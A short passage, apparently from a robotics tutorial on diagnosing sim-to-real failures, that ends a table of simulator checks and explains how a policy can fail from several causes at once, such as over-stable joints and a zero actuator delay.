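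| Audit energy and momentum in the first engine | Finds an unexplained gain | Finds none | Finds none |
| Vary physical values in the first engine | Unpredictable | Fails within the plausible range | Works within the plausible range |

A policy can fail for several reasons at once. For example, a policy trained with Bullet's built-in motor may rely on unrealistically stable joints and also be fitted to a delay of zero. If only one of these is corrected, the robot may still fall, as it did when Tan and colleagues added only the motor model or only the delay. The experimenter has to repeat the checks after each correction, and can confirm a cause only when removing it changes the result.
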